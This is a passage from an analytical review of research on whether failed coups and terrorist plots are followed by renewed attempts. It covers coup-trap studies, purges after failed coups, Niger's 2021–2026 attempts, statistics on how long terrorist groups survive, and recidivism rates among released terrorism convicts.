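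Gassebner and colleagues suggest that a recent coup can change those beliefs by showing that plotters can solve the coordination problem. A failed coup shows that some officers could organise in secret and were willing to act, but also that too few joined them or that the regime was stronger than they thought. Officers who draw the second lesson will be harder to recruit next time. Baker and colleagues' model doesn't show which effect is larger, because it treats each country and year as a separate game, with no direct influence of one attempt on the next.

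Coups don't appear to spread across borders, although they should if seeing one attempt were enough to prompt another. Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Miller, Joseph and Ohl, which found no contagion whichever links between countries they assumed to matter. In Gassebner and colleagues' regressions, the number of coups in the region in the previous year did not robustly predict coups. This is only weak evidence against the coordination mechanism, because officers learn little from a coup abroad about whether their own colleagues would join them.

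Coups might also lead to more coups by damaging the economy, but the evidence conflicts. African Arguments reports that growth falls by 4 to 5 percentage points in the year of an African coup, and suggests that economic and institutional damage explains part of the coup trap. Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups affected income growth. Even in African Arguments' analysis, a model based on such damage does better than chance but falls far short of explaining which countries have repeat coups.

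Individual cases are hard to assign to one explanation. In March 2009 an elite military unit in Madagascar helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in a coup. In October 2025 the same unit sided with protesters against him, and he fled the country. The head of the team that compiles the Colpus data cites this in Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* as an example of leaders falling by the means that brought them to power. The first coup may have taught the unit that it could remove a president, or the unit may have had that ability all along and first used it in 2009.

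### How countries left the trap

Some countries that had many coups stopped having them, as Bolivia did after 1984. So a country's proneness to coups can't be entirely permanent, even if it lasts for decades.

Latin America has the longest record of countries escaping repeated coups. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, studied 18 countries there across the twentieth century. They found that recent coups raised the risk that a president would be overthrown, but that the cycle ended where countries established open political competition. In those countries the risk was much lower on average and stayed about the same however long ago the last coup had been, while elsewhere it started high after a coup and fell with time.

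If every coup raised the risk of another and this effect slowly faded, the risk should decline over time in competitive systems too. It stays flat there, which is evidence against a simple version of state dependence. Perhaps a coup raises the risk of another only where the rules for winning power are closed or contested. The declining risk in the other countries could also come partly from a mixture of fragile and durable dictatorships, since the fragile ones fall early and the durable ones remain.

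Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found no link between coups and economic growth, inequality or the level of development, in sharp contrast to Londregan and Poole's emphasis on poverty. But according to Gassebner and colleagues' summary of Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán's study, neither political competition nor the time since the last coup was consistently significant. This may be because the two matter mainly in combination, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the study's result.

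Lehoucq (2026) develops the argument further in a book, *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, using a new list of military coups in the same number of countries between 1900 and 2014. The list contains more than 320 coups, slightly under half of which removed the president. That is about one coup per country every six and a half years, roughly four times the worldwide rate since 1950.

He argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition determine whether a country falls into the trap. His statistical model predicts 80% of the successful coups. Half of the coups it misses happened in the early twentieth century, when officers were reviving the coup as a way to change presidents. The rest grew out of severe conflicts between elected branches of government.

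Lehoucq also examined the model's false alarms, cases where it predicted an overthrow that never came. He found what he calls an "atmosphere of crisis", a widespread expectation that an unpopular president would not last. Plotters took advantage of this expectation, and whether they succeeded depended partly on skill and luck. This fits the coordination mechanism, because officers who expect the president to fall have less reason to fear joining the losing side. The finding also suggests that the expectation can outlast any one attempt.

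About half a dozen countries escaped the pattern of repeated coups, in one of two ways. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and then negotiated a way out through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

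In the four countries that took the electoral route, governments survived attacks on their authority before the countries became stable, so a failed coup can come near the end of a cycle of coups. But Lehoucq chose these countries because they escaped the cycle. To estimate how often a negotiated election or a purge ends it, researchers would also have to count the leaders who tried either one and were overthrown anyway.

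## Is a failed coup followed by less trouble than a successful one?

A failed coup exposes the people behind it, and the ruler can then jail, exile or kill them. It also shows everyone that the ruler has enemies inside the state who are willing to act. Studies of the coup trap mostly pool failed coups with successful ones, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

If exposure matters more, new attempts should be rarer after a failure, at least for a few years, and the ruler should last longer and hold more power than before. If the revealed weakness matters more, new attempts should come soon, probably from people who took no part in the failed one, and the ruler should have to make concessions. Both could happen in the same country, since the original plotters may no longer be a threat while the risk from everyone else remains as high as before.

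Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue in *The Rush To Personalize* that a failed coup exposes a dictator's enemies. He usually can't tell who is loyal, because the people around him hide their discontent, but a coup attempt forces senior officers to choose sides in public. Afterwards he knows whom to remove, and he is on full alert and so harder to surprise. Insiders who stayed out of the attempt have also learned that a rival faction might take over and exclude them, so they have more reason to accept measures that protect him.

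Timoneda and colleagues are less sure that a failed coup shows the ruler is strong. Coups often fail because of poor planning, lack of commitment or bad luck. Officers who blame the last failure on bad luck have little reason to expect a better-run attempt to fail too.

### Rulers who purge last longer

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, measured how severely leaders punished people after surviving a coup attempt and how long they then stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who purged their rivals lasted longer, and the harsher the purge, the longer they lasted. Democratic leaders gained no advantage from purges. Changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure.

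This is evidence about how long leaders survive, not how often somebody tries to remove them. Suppose a dictator faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt every year, and each attempt has an even chance of success. If nothing else removes him, he will last 20 years on average. Now suppose a purge halves the plotters' chance of success but doesn't change how often they try. He will last 40 years on average, but the chance of another attempt within five years is 41% either way.

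Muammar Gaddafi's rule in Libya partly fit this pattern. After a failed coup in 1975, he purged the ruling council, which shrank from twelve members to five, and he abolished it two years later. Members of his tribe, and later his family, moved into sensitive security posts. An air force unit at Tobruk still rebelled in August 1980, and he needed help from East German advisers to crush it. Another coup failed in October 1993. Gaddafi's response to the 1975 coup looks very effective in a study of survival, because he held power until 2011, but the failed coups of 1975 and 1980 were each followed by another attempt, which is what a study of renewal counts.

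The link between purges and survival may also have little to do with deterrence. Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* shows that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when the elite is temporarily less able to mount a coup. A dictator in serious danger may avoid a purge because it could provoke a coup. A harsh purge may therefore be a sign that the ruler was already fairly safe and would probably have lasted longer than most without it. Purges are risky even for such rulers. Timoneda and colleagues point out that a sweeping purge can alienate the remaining officers and still miss some conspirators.

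In the dissertation *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, written under the name Jun Koga, Sudduth argued that both failed and successful coups briefly make it harder for the elite to coordinate against the ruler. Data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries, from 1969 to 2003, supported the argument. If this is right, a ruler who has just seized power has much the same opportunity to purge as one who has just survived a coup, so that opportunity is a weak reason to expect less trouble after a failed coup than after a successful one.

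### Dictators gain power after a failure

Timoneda and colleagues tested whether dictators use this opportunity to concentrate power in their own hands. Their data cover dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and include 139 failed coups. They scored how personal a dictator's power was on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the score's eight components concern the security forces, such as whether the dictator has created a guard loyal only to him. The other four concern the ruling party and appointments to high office.

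The score rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and 0.06 when the dictator survived one. The model predicts a score of about 0.37 at the time of a failed coup and 0.50 two years later, a rise of 36%. The change was clear in the security forces, but weaker and not statistically significant in the party. The estimated effect was smaller and at best weakly significant in an analysis of dictators' whole time in office with added control variables, so the main effect seems to be a quick rise after the failed coup.

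Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone, moved especially fast after a coup against him failed in March 1971. Within days he signed a defence pact with Guinea, whose president sent 200 to 300 troops to protect him. He paid loyal soldiers to accept the foreign troops and their own disarmament. Eleven days after the coup attempt, he proposed a new paramilitary force to counterbalance the army. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.58.

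Part of the general result is nearly true by definition, because purging officers is one of the score's eight components and dictators often purge after a coup. But the result for the security forces held when Timoneda and colleagues left purges out. They also considered whether dictators use any emergency as a pretext, and found no strong short-term rise in the score after failed assassinations or the start of civil wars. This fits their theory, because those threats come from outside the regime and dictators learn little from them about which insiders are disloyal.

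In some countries the dictator was already gathering power, and the coup was an attempt to stop him. Houari Boumédiène of Algeria stopped convening his ruling council in 1967 and, on 10 December, dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Four days later Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who led the rival faction, attempted a coup. Such cases don't seem to explain the overall pattern, though, because the average score was flat or slightly falling in the three years before a failed coup.

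None of these results concern new attempts. To estimate the causal effect, Timoneda and colleagues compared 23 rulers who survived a coup with similar rulers who had not faced a failed one. They selected the 23 partly because no successful coup had followed within three years. That makes sense for tracking the same ruler over time, but it excludes every ruler who survived one coup and soon fell to the next, and those cases would matter most for measuring new attempts.

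### Whether failed coups lead to democracy

A ruler might also respond to a failed coup by giving up some power. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016) that a failed coup warns a dictator that he may soon lose power, and that he may prefer risking an election to waiting for the next attempt. Using data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, they found that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance of democratisation in a given year. Successful coups had nearly the same effect. They accepted that democratisation was still rare after a failed coup and that bad outcomes were far more likely.

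Open political competition seems to have ended the cycle of coups in parts of Latin America, so if they are right, some failed coups should make further attempts less likely. Timoneda and colleagues doubt that sharing power would protect a dictator, because it gives insiders more means to organise against him.

Powell later co-wrote a rebuttal of his own finding, *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha 2019), which re-examined the 13 democratic transitions that had followed failed coups in the original data. Six of them had also followed a recent successful coup. In five more, the ruler had lost power in some other way. Assassins killed Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, for example, and mass protests drove out Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. In these 11 cases, the fall of the old ruler is a more obvious explanation for democracy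 than the failed coup.

The remaining cases are Madagascar and Zambia. In Madagascar, the president had already scheduled elections when an armed group seized a radio station in July 1992, and later reports identified the group as followers of a radical preacher. Zambia fits Thyne and Powell's argument better. Kenneth Kaunda had offered a referendum on one-party rule shortly before soldiers announced his overthrow on 30 June 1990. After the coup failed, he skipped the referendum and allowed a multiparty election, which he lost. Powell and colleagues accept this as some evidence that a failed coup changed policy, though mass protests had already forced Kaunda to make concessions.

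They also found a problem with timing, which is clearest in Mali. A coup removed the country's dictator in March 1991, and the new leaders began a transition to elected government. In July, other soldiers tried to seize power. The transitional leader said they did so because they opposed handing it to civilians. They failed, and the elections went ahead. The statistics count this as a failed coup followed by democracy, although the plotters had apparently wanted to prevent it. This error occurs because the data record when a transition was completed, not when it began.

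Recording the start would be difficult, because rulers make promises they don't intend to keep. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, appointed a long-time opponent as prime minister in 1991 and sacked him a month later.

Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually reinforces whatever course the country was already on, because it gives the government a reason to remove its opponents. In September 2015, part of Burkina Faso's presidential guard attempted a coup to stop a democratic transition. After the coup failed, parliament quickly dissolved the unit, and the country held elections that November. In Kenya, by contrast, Daniel arap Moi used a failed coup in 1982 to justify tightening his party's control of the state.

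The review by Powell and colleagues seriously weakens the evidence that failed coups double the chance of democracy, but it is less convincing about what failed coups do instead. Apart from Kenya, the cases they traced in detail all ended in democracy, and testing their conclusion would require looking at the many failed coups that did not. A 2017 replication by John Chin, which Timoneda and colleagues cite, supports their criticism. It found that some types of successful coup made democracy more likely but that failed coups did not.

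### New attempts after failures and after successes

None of these studies compares the risk of a new attempt after failed coups with the risk after successful ones, and nobody else appears to have published that comparison. Easton and Siverson measured how long leaders survive, Timoneda and colleagues measured the concentration of power, and Thyne and Powell measured democratisation.

Researchers could probably use existing lists of coups to estimate the hazard of a new attempt separately after failures and after successes. Luck partly determines which coups succeed, which would make the comparison fairer. But officers who already belong to the political elite succeed much more often than others, so the two groups of coups would differ in who led them.

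Individual cases suggest that the same people may be more likely to try again after a successful coup than after a failed one. A failed coup often ends with its leaders dead, in prison or abroad, whereas a successful one leaves them armed, close to power and able to turn against each other. Zbiri's support had been critical to the 1965 coup that brought Boumédiène to power. In Sierra Leone, Colonel John Bangura led the 1968 coup that allowed Stevens to take office, then took over the leadership of the coup that failed in 1971. In Madagascar, two officers who had helped Andry Rajoelina seize power in March 2009 tried to overthrow him in November 2010. These cases are too few to give a rate, and the researchers who described them chose them for other purposes.

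Defeat doesn't always stop the plotters, either. Zbiri went into hiding and organised several assassination attempts before fleeing to Tunisia in June 1968. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings was arrested for a failed coup in May 1979, and within weeks a second coup freed him and put him in power.

Recent events in the Sahel also suggest that successful coups do not prevent further trouble. Military governments took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), each has since faced a revolt or reported an attempt or plot against it. In Mali and Burkina Faso, though, the evidence comes largely from the governments themselves, which had an interest in finding enemies.

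### Three attempts in Niger

Niger had a failed coup, a successful one and another failure in less than six years. In March 2021, days before President-elect Mohamed Bazoum took office, members of the air force tried to seize the presidential palace. The Presidential Guard defeated them in a firefight, and officers linked to the attempt were jailed (Davis 2023, *Attempted coup in Niger likely to increase internal and regional instability*). The Guard's commander was General Abdourahamane Tiani, who held the post for twelve years before he took power himself.

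On 26 July 2023 Niger's Presidential Guard detained President Bazoum in the palace. According to McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, this looked at first like a mutiny by the Guard's commander, Tiani, and 350 of his men. The presidency announced that the army was ready to attack the Guard. Instead, commanders from across the security forces backed the coup, and Tiani became the country's ruler.

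The third attempt came on the night of 28 August 2026. Soldiers attacked the palace and the state broadcaster, and the Presidential Guard drove them back to an air base at the capital's airport, according to the defence publisher Janes. The rebels outnumbered the guards sent to retake the base. An analyst cited in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) said it was unclear who was in control until Russia's Africa Corps, a force of 200 to 300 in Niger, intervened on the ground and from the air.

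Many of the rebels had been fighting jihadist groups, and they were angry about mounting losses, food rations and poor equipment. Most appear to have come from BSR-COS, an elite special forces unit. The army created this unit after the 2023 coup, according to DW's *Niger* (2026).

| Attempt | Who moved against the ruler | Who defended him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Members of the air force | Presidential Guard | Failed |
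| July 2023 | Presidential Guard, later backed by other commanders | The army threatened to, but did not | Succeeded |
| August 2026 | Front-line soldiers, mainly from BSR-COS | Presidential Guard and Russia's Africa Corps | Failed |

Another coup attempt followed in the same country two years and four months after the 2021 failure, and a further one three years and one month after the 2023 success. None of these accounts identifies anyone who took part in more than one attempt, and the main unit behind the 2026 attempt did not exist at the time of the other two. Air force personnel did appear in the televised announcement of the 2023 coup, so the same branch of the military was involved twice.

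The count of three attempts depends on how the last one is classified. Niger's government called it a mutiny. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) says the choice of targets suggests a coup, because the palace, the broadcaster and the airport are the usual targets of coups in the region. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) was more cautious, saying the public evidence did not yet establish an organised plan to seize power. Powell and Thyne have provisionally counted it as a coup attempt. If they remove it, their data will show that no attempt has followed the 2023 coup so far.

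Niger fits poorly with the theory that failed coups reveal who is loyal. Timoneda and colleagues treat active opposition to a coup as a clear signal of loyalty, but the Guard fought off the 2021 attempt and then overthrew President Bazoum two years later. Although the failed attempt exposed some disloyal air force officers, it gave Bazoum no useful warning about Tiani, the Guard's commander.

Tiani's response to the 2026 attempt only partly resembles a purge. An opponent of the government told DW that the authorities had arrested about 40 officers and non-commissioned officers from a unit of roughly a thousand. On 11 September Tiani replaced the head of the armed forces, Moussa Salaou Barmou, a member of the junta since 2023. He gave no reason, according to ABC News' *Niger’s junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026), and Barmou was reportedly under house arrest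 within days. But in the same reshuffle Tiani promoted the officer who had commanded the air base the rebels seized, according to ActuNiger's *le Général Tiani remanie le commandement militaire après la mutinerie de Niamey* (2026).

It is too early to tell whether these measures will prevent another attempt. Replacing generals may remove some rivals, but, as allAfrica points out, it does not help soldiers who lack ammunition and reinforcements. Tiani also still depends on the Presidential Guard for his safety, as Bazoum did after 2021.

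## How many terrorist groups survive their early failures?

Terrorist organisations are easier to track than coup plotters, because most have a name and many outlast the people who carry out any one attack. Researchers have mostly studied how long these organisations last. That is indirect evidence about whether they try again after a failure, since a group that has broken up can't.

The most famous estimate comes from a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport. He wrote that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" of modern terrorist organisations last less than a year, and that nearly half of the rest are gone by their tenth year. Researchers did not yet have today's large worldwide lists of groups, although Martha Crenshaw had published a study in 1991 of how long groups lasted in a less comprehensive global sample. Dozens of later works repeated Rapoport's estimate,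 and one inflated it to "well over 90 percent". In a 2004 edition Rapoport applied it only to left-wing groups, but most scholars who cite him have missed the change.

*Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips 2017) checked that estimate against the eight largest worldwide lists of groups. Most of these lists draw on records kept by the research organisation RAND or on the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a catalogue of attacks. One uses ITERATE, which covers only attacks with an international element.

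| Source of the list | Period | Groups | Lasted a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1968–2006 | 648 | 25% |
| RAND and the list above | 1970–2007 | 586 | 26% |
| RAND and GTD | 1987–2005 | 633 | 28% |
| RAND (random sample of 897 groups) | 1968–2007 | 100 | 59% |
| ITERATE | 1968–2007 | 1,414 | 67% |
| GTD | 1970–2010 | 2,223 | 68% |
| GTD | 1970–2013 | 2,437 | 71% |
| GTD | 1970–2007 | 2,103 | 74% |

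None of the eight lists supports a first-year failure rate of 90%. The rate is about a quarter in three lists and about two thirds in the other five, with none between 28% and 59%. The average is 52%, and Phillips concludes that perhaps half of terrorist groups fail to outlast their first year, but the average describes none of the lists well. Several lists also share a source, so they are not eight independent estimates.

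### Why the lists disagree

The three lists with the lowest rates each have about 600 groups, while most of the others have well over a thousand. Researchers who search more widely find more obscure groups, which tend to be short-lived, so short lists probably make terrorist groups look more durable than they are.

Long lists have the opposite problem, because some of the names on them aren't separate groups. An established organisation may claim an attack under an alias, or a lone attacker may invent a group to claim it. A name that appears only once counts as a group that died in its first year. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2012) had to clean RAND's data by hand to compile the list of 586 groups in *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*. They found the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for example, under three versions of its name.

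Estimates differ even between studies that use similar data. Jones and Libicki (2008) compiled a list of 648 groups from RAND's data for *How Terrorist Groups End*, and 25% of those groups lasted a year or less. Jodi Vittori used largely the same data for nearly the same years, but 59% of the groups in her random sample of 100 lasted a year or less. Chance would rarely shift the figure for a sample of that size by more than ten percentage points, so most of the gap must come from how the researchers decided what counts as a group and when it began and ended.

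How a study decides when a group ended is especially important for measuring renewal. Suppose a group attacks in 1980, goes quiet for four years and attacks again in 1985. Some studies treat a long enough pause as the end of a group, so they would record two groups that each lasted a year or less. Gaibulloev and Sandler would record one group that lasted at least five years, because they took their end dates from Jones and Libicki, who looked for evidence that a group had really ended. The Basque group ETA and Peru's Shining Path both paused their attacks for a year or more without disbanding. A study that relies on pauses would count them as new groups when they returned to violence.

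Rapoport's other claim, that nearly half of the groups that survive a year end by their tenth year, has held up better. Phillips found figures of 35%, 58%, 62% and 78% in four of the lists. The 35% is for Gaibulloev and Sandler's list, though they report 56%. Their figure seems to include young groups that were still active when the data ended, because they say that 68% of their groups existed for ten years or less, but only 63% had ended.

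### The groups that nobody listed

These lists start mainly from recorded attacks, so they leave out groups that the police broke up before a first attack. Suppose 100 groups form and the police stop 40 of them in time. If half of the other 60 end within a year, a list of attackers will show a first-year failure rate of 50%, but the true rate is 70%.

The political scientist Janet Lewis found a large gap of this kind in Uganda. For *How Insurgency Begins*, she tried to identify every rebel group formed there since 1986, including those that failed almost at once, and found 16. Four of them, including the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), became serious threats to the government. The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or drove them out of the country.

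Most of these failures are missing from the standard data on civil conflict. The list compiled by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which requires 25 reported battle deaths in a year, includes seven of the 16 groups. The Correlates of War list includes only the LRA, and dates its conflict from 1993, five years after the group formed. The true rate of early failure was 12 out of 16, or 75%. The Correlates of War list would give a rate of zero, and the Uppsala and Oslo list would give 43% if its seven groups include all four that became serious threats.

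New rebel groups leave few traces because they are small, poorly armed and often don't yet have a name. Even a weak state can destroy them if a few villagers reveal where they are. Lewis argues that their survival depends mainly on whether local people keep quiet, which is more likely where family networks spread favourable rumours about the rebels.

Lewis studied rural insurgents in a weak state, and the proportions may be different for terrorist cells in cities, but they still offer a rough check on Rapoport's 90%. Raising Phillips's average of 52% to 90% would require almost four unlisted groups for every listed one, all of them short-lived. Raising the 71% in the largest GTD list to 90% would require about two. In Uganda, the list with seven groups missed nine, or about 1.3 for every one it included. So 90% could be right for all the groups that ever form, but only if lists of terrorist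 groups miss an even larger share than that conflict list did.

One partial remedy is to list organisations whether or not they have used violence. Michael Suttmoeller, Steven Chermak and Joshua Freilich have compared violent and nonviolent groups on the American far right and studied whether taking part in violence affects how long they last. This works for groups that recruit openly, but it would still miss a secret cell that the police never found.

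### What predicts survival

Of Gaibulloev and Sandler's 586 groups, 371 ended between 1970 and 2007. The groups lasted about ten years on average, so roughly 6% ended in a typical year. The table shows how much various features of a group changed its yearly chance of ending, with the other measured features held constant.

| Difference between groups | Change in the yearly chance of ending |
|---|---|
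| 10% more members | 0.1 to 0.2 points lower |
| A base in one more country | About 1 point lower |
| Left-wing or nationalist instead of religious | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Right-wing instead of religious | 4 to 6 points higher |
| Based in Europe or Central Asia instead of the Middle East or North Africa | About 2 points higher |

These effects are large, given that a typical group has a 6% chance of ending each year. If the effect of size holds over a wide range, a group with ten times as many members would be roughly 2 to 5 percentage points less likely to end in a given year. But Gaibulloev and Sandler measured each group's membership at its peak, and groups that last longer have more time to grow, which may explain part of the link between size and survival.

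Group size is the most consistent predictor of survival. *Terrorist Group Survival as a Measure of Effectiveness* (Phillips, 2018) compared ten worldwide studies and found that larger groups lasted longer in six of the seven that measured size. Groups with allies lasted longer in all three studies that measured alliances. Being religious or operating in a democracy made little consistent difference.

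The share of terrorist groups that end in their first year also varies less by ideology than by which list of groups is used. In Jones and Libicki's data, 29% of left-wing groups and 27% of religious groups ended in their first year. In Vittori's data, 67% of left-wing groups and 55% of religious groups did.

Kahn (2025), in *No Time to Die*, studied 652 groups between 1970 and 2016 and found that alliances lengthened survival. She used a method that models the network of alliances and the survival of groups together, because ordinary statistical models ignore how allied groups affect one another, which could make alliances appear to help when they don't. She also found that moderately deadly groups were the most likely to end. She argues that governments feel little urgency about groups that kill few people, and that the deadliest groups have the resources to evade even a determined government,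 while groups in between do enough damage to provoke a crackdown but are too weak to withstand it. However, Kahn had to drop about a hundred groups missing from her main source on alliances, and these were probably among the more obscure.

Studies disagree about whether competition between terrorist groups shortens their lives. In *Survival of the Fittest* (2014), Joseph Young and Laura Dugan argued that rivalry for supporters determines which groups last. Groups with more competitors in the same country tended to end sooner, but the group with the most attacks in its country was less likely to end. Gaibulloev and Sandler also counted the other groups in a country, and in two of their four main models a higher number helped a group survive, perhaps because the government had to divide its attention. Phillips measured violence between groups instead of counting them, and found that groups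 with a violent rival lasted longer if the rival had very different political aims. It is therefore hard to say whether one group's failure makes its competitors more likely to survive.

In *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations*, Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer studied the 1,414 groups in the ITERATE data. Most were active only once, and the paper calls these "one-hit wonders". Across all the groups, the chance of ending was highest in the first year and then fell, largely because the one-hit wonders dropped out early. The fall therefore doesn't show that each year of survival makes a group less likely to end. Among groups that attacked repeatedly, the chance of ending rose with age. This rise is partly a result of how the sample was defined, because a group had to survive long enough to attack again before it could be included.

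The groups that keep going tend to attack more often over time. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) examined nearly 400 groups between 1968 and 2008 and found that the time between attacks shortened as a group gained experience, though the attacks did not become deadlier. Their explanation is that publicity from attacks attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan their own attacks at the same time as the existing ones. In their simulation, the gap between attacks is inversely proportional to the number of attacks so far, so a group that waited 200 days after its first attack would wait about 20 after its tenth.

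For a group like this, the number of attempts grows quickly even if each attempt's chance of causing a catastrophe stays the same. But the simulation leaves out the government's response and assumes that every attack attracts recruits. A bomb that fails to go off may attract none, and may lead the police to the cell that planted it.

### How groups end

Of Jones and Libicki's 648 groups, 268 had ended by 2006, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active, according to RAND's brief on *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008). Of the groups that had ended, 43% ended by reaching a political settlement, 40% because the police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members, 10% by winning and 7% through military force.

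These percentages leave out the groups that splintered, though people often quote them as if they covered every group that disappeared. Splintering was more common than any of the four endings, since even the most common of those, at 43% of 268, accounts for only about 115 groups. It also reveals the least about whether the violence stopped, because a splintered group's members may carry on in smaller factions.

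Only 27 groups, or 4% of the full list, achieved victory. They had lasted 12 years on average, compared with 7 for groups that ended in other ways or splintered. More than a quarter of groups with over 10,000 members won, while groups with fewer than 1,000 seldom did. Lasting longer may have given the winners more chances, as the IRA's Brighton statement implies. But strength would help a group both to last and to win, so we can't conclude from these figures that persistence alone makes victory more likely.

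### What longevity leaves out

None of these studies measures what a group did after a failed operation. Blomberg and colleagues come closest, by estimating whether a group that has attacked once will attack again, but they start from a successful attack. A similar study of failures looks feasible because the GTD includes attacks that were launched but failed, though it would not cover plots that the police foiled before launch.

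The existing lists give a rough lower limit on the share of groups that attack again after an attack of any kind. Between 26% and 32% of groups in the GTD lists lasted more than a year, so they must have attacked at least twice. The true share is higher, because some groups will have attacked several times within a year and then stopped. The lists also miss repeat attacks by organisations that used a different name each time, because they count each name as a separate group.

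Survival rates can also overstate how often groups try again after a failure. A group may keep its name and members for years without planning another attack, or it may continue attacking but never again try the kind of operation that failed.

However, a group's members may remain violent after the group ends. The group that took the name al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2004 had already been fighting there under another name. Vision of Humanity, the website that publishes the Global Terrorism Index, warns in its commentary on the 2026 edition that networks can reorganise after a government disrupts one group. A researcher who tracks groups by name could record such a case as one group that failed and never tried again, followed by an unrelated new group. To avoid that mistake, the researcher needs to track the people involved.

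## After a failed or foiled plot, do the same people, or imitators, try again?

Plotters caught by the police usually go to prison, and others die in the attempt, so most of the evidence on whether the same people try again comes from those who are later released. Recidivism, or a return to crime, is only a rough measure of this, because someone can return to crime, or even to terrorism, without attempting another attack.

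Prison reduces the opportunity for a new attempt but doesn't remove it. Abdulrahman El Bahnasawy was serving a 40-year sentence for plotting attacks in New York City for the jihadist group Islamic State when he stabbed a corrections officer with a weapon he had made from a jailhouse desk. A note that investigators found soon afterwards described the stabbing as a terrorist attack for the group. He pleaded guilty in November 2025, according to *Terrorism's Second Act* (Beck, Hughes and Carmichael, 2026). A study that counts only attempts made after release from prison would omit this one.

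### Convicted terrorists who leave prison

*The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021), the largest American study, covers 629 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offences after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By June 2020, 354 of them had been released, and 11 of those (3.1%) had since committed another crime. Nine other people had reoffended while in prison. The follow-up was fairly long, since at least 183 of the 354 had been free for more than nine years.

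The 11 mostly committed ordinary crimes, such as forgery, drug offences and driving without a licence. Only one reoffended in a way that might be linked to terrorism. He had originally smuggled people for profit, including members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and he joined a smuggling ring again after his release, but nothing in his second set of convictions shows that he was still working with extremists. So zero or one of the 354 returned to terrorism. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.8%, a group this size would have no cases about 6% of the time.

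Many of these people had never tried to attack anyone. Only about a third of the full sample had convictions for violent offences, which included weapons training, and more than a third had convictions for financial offences. A low reoffending rate among fundraisers is weak evidence about how often people try again after building a bomb that fails to go off.

Hodwitz concludes that stricter supervision is unnecessary. The figures suggest that it would prevent very little recorded terrorism, but we can't tell from them what would happen if supervision were reduced. Courts had sentenced 78% of the sample to supervised release, for an average of almost eight years. Two of the 11 reoffenders had broken parole rules, one by using a computer and the other by driving without a licence. Supervision this close might stop some people before they plot again.

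Belgium has a similarly low rate of reoffending for terrorism but a higher rate for ordinary crime. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) used the national criminal record to follow 407 people convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Ten (2.5%) received another terrorism conviction, and 76 (18.7%) received a new conviction of any kind. Just over half of the first new offences were traffic violations.

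Thomas Renard studied a longer period in Belgium and found that 2.3% of 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism between 1990 and 2019 had a second terrorism conviction. The share rises to 4.8% if it includes people who returned to terrorism, or may have, without a second conviction. Most of those who returned went to fight abroad or tried to, usually in Syria, and none joined an attack plot the second time.

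Hodwitz also collected figures from other countries. The table sets some of them beside the American and Belgian results.

| People followed | What counted as a return | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 354 freed in the United States, followed to June 2020 | Any new crime | 3.1% |
| 407 convicted in Belgium, 2006–2024 | New terrorism conviction | 2.5% |
| 557 jihadists convicted in Belgium, 1990–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 2.3% |
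| 196 freed in the United Kingdom, 2013–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 3.1% |
| Jihadists in Spain, 2004–2018 | Return to terrorism, in prison or afterwards | About 7% |
| 453 freed in Northern Ireland in 1998 | Rearrest within 13 years | 5% |

For comparison, between 30% and 60% of ordinary offenders reoffend within three to five years of release. The gap is partly because the figures for ordinary offenders count any new crime, while most of the figures in the table count only terrorism. But Hodwitz also counted any crime and found a reoffending rate of only 3.1%.

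Silke and Morrison's policy brief *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2020) offers several explanations for the low rates, including close monitoring, terrorists' political motives and the smaller part that psychiatric problems play in their offending. The political explanation fits Northern Ireland, where the releases were part of a peace agreement and the prisoners' organisations had largely stopped fighting. It gives less reason to expect low rates among people whose side is still fighting when they are released.

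### Why the recorded rates are probably too low

Vande Velde and Mine call their figures conservative lower bounds. They measured the follow-up period from conviction because the criminal record doesn't show when people left prison. Because the median sentence for terrorism in Belgium is about five years, many of the 407 people spent much of that period in prison. Group leaders had a 73% lower risk of a new conviction at any given time than people who had only provided material support. This is more likely because leaders received longer sentences than because they had a change of heart.

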